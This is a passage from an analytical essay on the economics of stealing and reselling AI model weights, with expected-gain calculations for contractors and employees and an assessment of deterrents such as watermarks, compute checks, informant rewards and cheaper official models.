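Some victims refuse to pay on any terms. In *AI #192*, an October 2026 issue of an AI newsletter, Zvi praises GMO for flatly refusing to pay hackers who had demanded a huge ransom. TeamPCP offered the stolen code to outsiders as well as to Mistral, so it did not rely on Mistral to pay.

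A ransom demand also starts an investigation. Suppose that the contractor demands $50 million, that q rises to 50% because the developer and the police are now looking for it, and that L is $20 million. The demand pays only if the developer has at least a 40% chance of paying:

0.5 × 0.4 × $50 million = 0.5 × $20 million

Free publication brings in no money, so the break-even probability is zero. But Becker counts psychological rewards as income, so publication could still appeal to an angry employee or to someone who believes that all models should be open. Banerjee suggests ideology as a possible motive for hackers but doubts that states would publish, because they would suffer diplomatically if the world knew they had stolen an American model. He notes that the developer could easily recognise its own model. A patron that wanted to hide its role would have good reason to punish a contractor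 who published the weights.

Someone who fails to resell stolen files might also publish them. Insider Gaming's *The GTA 5 source code was sold for just $2,000* describes leaked messages in which a group had bought the code of the video game Grand Theft Auto 5, tried to resell it for up to $6,000, and found no buyers even at lower prices. One member then released it for free. The story rests on those messages, and game code is very different from model weights, but the case shows how a failed resale could still spread stolen files, because a seller with nothing left to gain from secrecy may stop protecting them.

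### Three cases

Whether keeping and reselling pays depends heavily on the model and the seller. Suppose a contractor has stolen a released model that has close open-weight substitutes. In the earlier example, with a four-month lead that shrinks steadily, the weights were worth about $3.9 million to the buyer, so half their value would be roughly $2 million. This case assumes that the buyer pays that half, that q is 10%, and that L is $20 million.

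If the model is unreleased and has rare abilities, R would be $50 million, half of Banerjee's guess of $100 million. Few parties would have such a model, so suspicion might fall on the contractor more easily, and this case therefore uses a q of 30%. L stays at $20 million for now.

Finally, suppose an underpaid employee copies the contractor's files and finds a buyer willing to pay $300,000. The employee has a 20% chance of being caught and, if caught, would lose $1 million, mostly through prison.

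The table changes one input at a time and gives the expected gain from selling.

| Change | Released model | Unreleased model | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.2 million | $29 million | $40,000 |
| R halves | −$1.1 million | $11.5 million | −$80,000 |
| R doubles | $1.6 million | $64 million | $280,000 |
| q halves | $0.9 million | $39.5 million | $170,000 |
| q doubles | −$2.4 million | $8 million | −$220,000 |
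| L halves | $0.8 million | $32 million | $140,000 |
| L doubles | −$2.2 million | $23 million | −$160,000 |

For the released model and the employee, halving or doubling a single input can reverse the answer. Nobody knows these inputs to within a factor of two, so we can't tell from the calculation whether either sale would pay. Selling the released model probably wouldn't, though. If the contractor collected only about a third of the agreed $2 million, as Williams seems to have done with his contracts, the break-even probability would fall from 9% to about 3%.

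Reselling the unreleased model looks profitable throughout the table. The expected gain would disappear if R fell to $8.6 million, q rose to 71%, or L rose to $117 million. R is the most doubtful input, because it assumes that the contractor finds a rich buyer in time and convinces the buyer that the weights are genuine. If the contractor has only a one-in-five chance of collecting the $50 million but takes the full risk by trying, the expected gain falls from $29 million to $1 million.

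Changing one input at a time also ignores how the inputs are connected. A model that is worth more to a buyer is usually worth more to the patron, which would then investigate harder and punish more severely. Even if R is $50 million, selling has an expected loss of $25 million when q is 50% and L is $100 million. A contractor might still sell such a model if its patron did not understand the model's value or had little control over the contractor.

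A sale by an employee would bring a much lower price but may be harder to prevent, because the employee has far less to lose than the company's owners. An employee who thought prison was unlikely, and so expected to lose only $100,000, would have an expected gain of $220,000 from the same sale. The employee's main obstacle is reaching a buyer who would trust an unknown individual with no company or broker behind him.

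### What would change the calculation

Per-copy marks raise q, but perhaps only slightly, because a developer's mark identifies the copy that leaked, not the person who sold it. For the unreleased model, raising q from 30% to 35% would reduce the expected gain only from $29 million to $25.5 million. A patron's mark could do more, because it might clear a contractor that had not sold anything. If this cut the chance of wrongful punishment from 10% to 2%, the break-even probability for a $2 million sale would fall from 18% to 11%.

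Checks on rented computing lower R by excluding some buyers that lack their own hardware. They may also raise q, since a rental company's records could help investigators. They would do little to stop a government from running the model on its own machines, so they would hardly affect resale of the unreleased model, which is the most dangerous kind.

Some criminals can also avoid the checks by using other people's machines. Greig reports that one of the October break-ins at Fireworks AI involved running an "unauthorized workload" on the company's development machines. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that searches the internet for unprotected AI models and uses them to plan break-ins. Researchers at the security company Symantec captured the tool's instructions with a decoy server, which received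 more than 127,000 outside requests while they monitored it. The tool uses models that the victims already run, which suggests that criminals have a free substitute for a stolen frontier model. It doesn't show that hijacked servers could hold a stolen one.

Rewards for informants raise q and can also lower R, because a buyer who fears informants will pay less. Suppose that ten people know about a sale and decide independently whether to report it. If a reward raises each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 4%, the chance that at least one does rises from 18% to 34%. The employee's break-even probability is 23%, so this increase could prevent that sale.

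The American reward of up to $10 million in the i-Soon case exceeds most of the resale prices considered here. But a tip to American investigators may not reach the patron, and the contractor may be safe from arrest at home. Rewards can also attract false accusations, which make honesty less valuable to contractors that have sold nothing.

Better pay from the patron raises L, because the contractor or employee has more to lose. Becker argued that higher legal income reduces the incentive to commit crimes. If the employee stood to lose another $300,000 in future pay, the expected gain of $40,000 would become an expected loss of $20,000. Good pay doesn't always work, as Williams's salary shows. Higher pay would also be an odd remedy for the developer to want, since a patron that paid more might attract better hackers and steal more models, even as it suffered fewer leaks.

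A shorter lead over the substitutes lowers R, and the effect can be large because the buyer loses some of the lead to delays. In the released-model example, cutting the lead from four months to three would lower what a buyer would pay from about $2 million to about $0.9 million, and the break-even probability from 9% to 4.5%.

More capable open-weight releases would shorten the lead, but they would also give those abilities to everyone, including people who could never have bought stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that stolen closed weights pose risks similar to those of open weights, possibly without any of the protective measures. Releasing a dangerous model to keep anyone from profiting by selling it would therefore cause much of the harm that preventing the sale was meant to avoid. An open release makes more sense when the abilities are useful but not especially dangerous.

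Developers could also lower R by selling cheaper models of their own, which would make stolen weights less attractive without making any frontier weights public. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) analyses a similar choice for firms whose competitors train models on their outputs. In its economic model, penalties are very effective at preventing this, but they also let the leading firm charge monopoly prices, which hurts users. Self-distillation, in which the firm distils its own model, limits copying while preserving some competition. Cheaper official models would do little to discourage a buyer that wanted secrecy or a model without safeguards.
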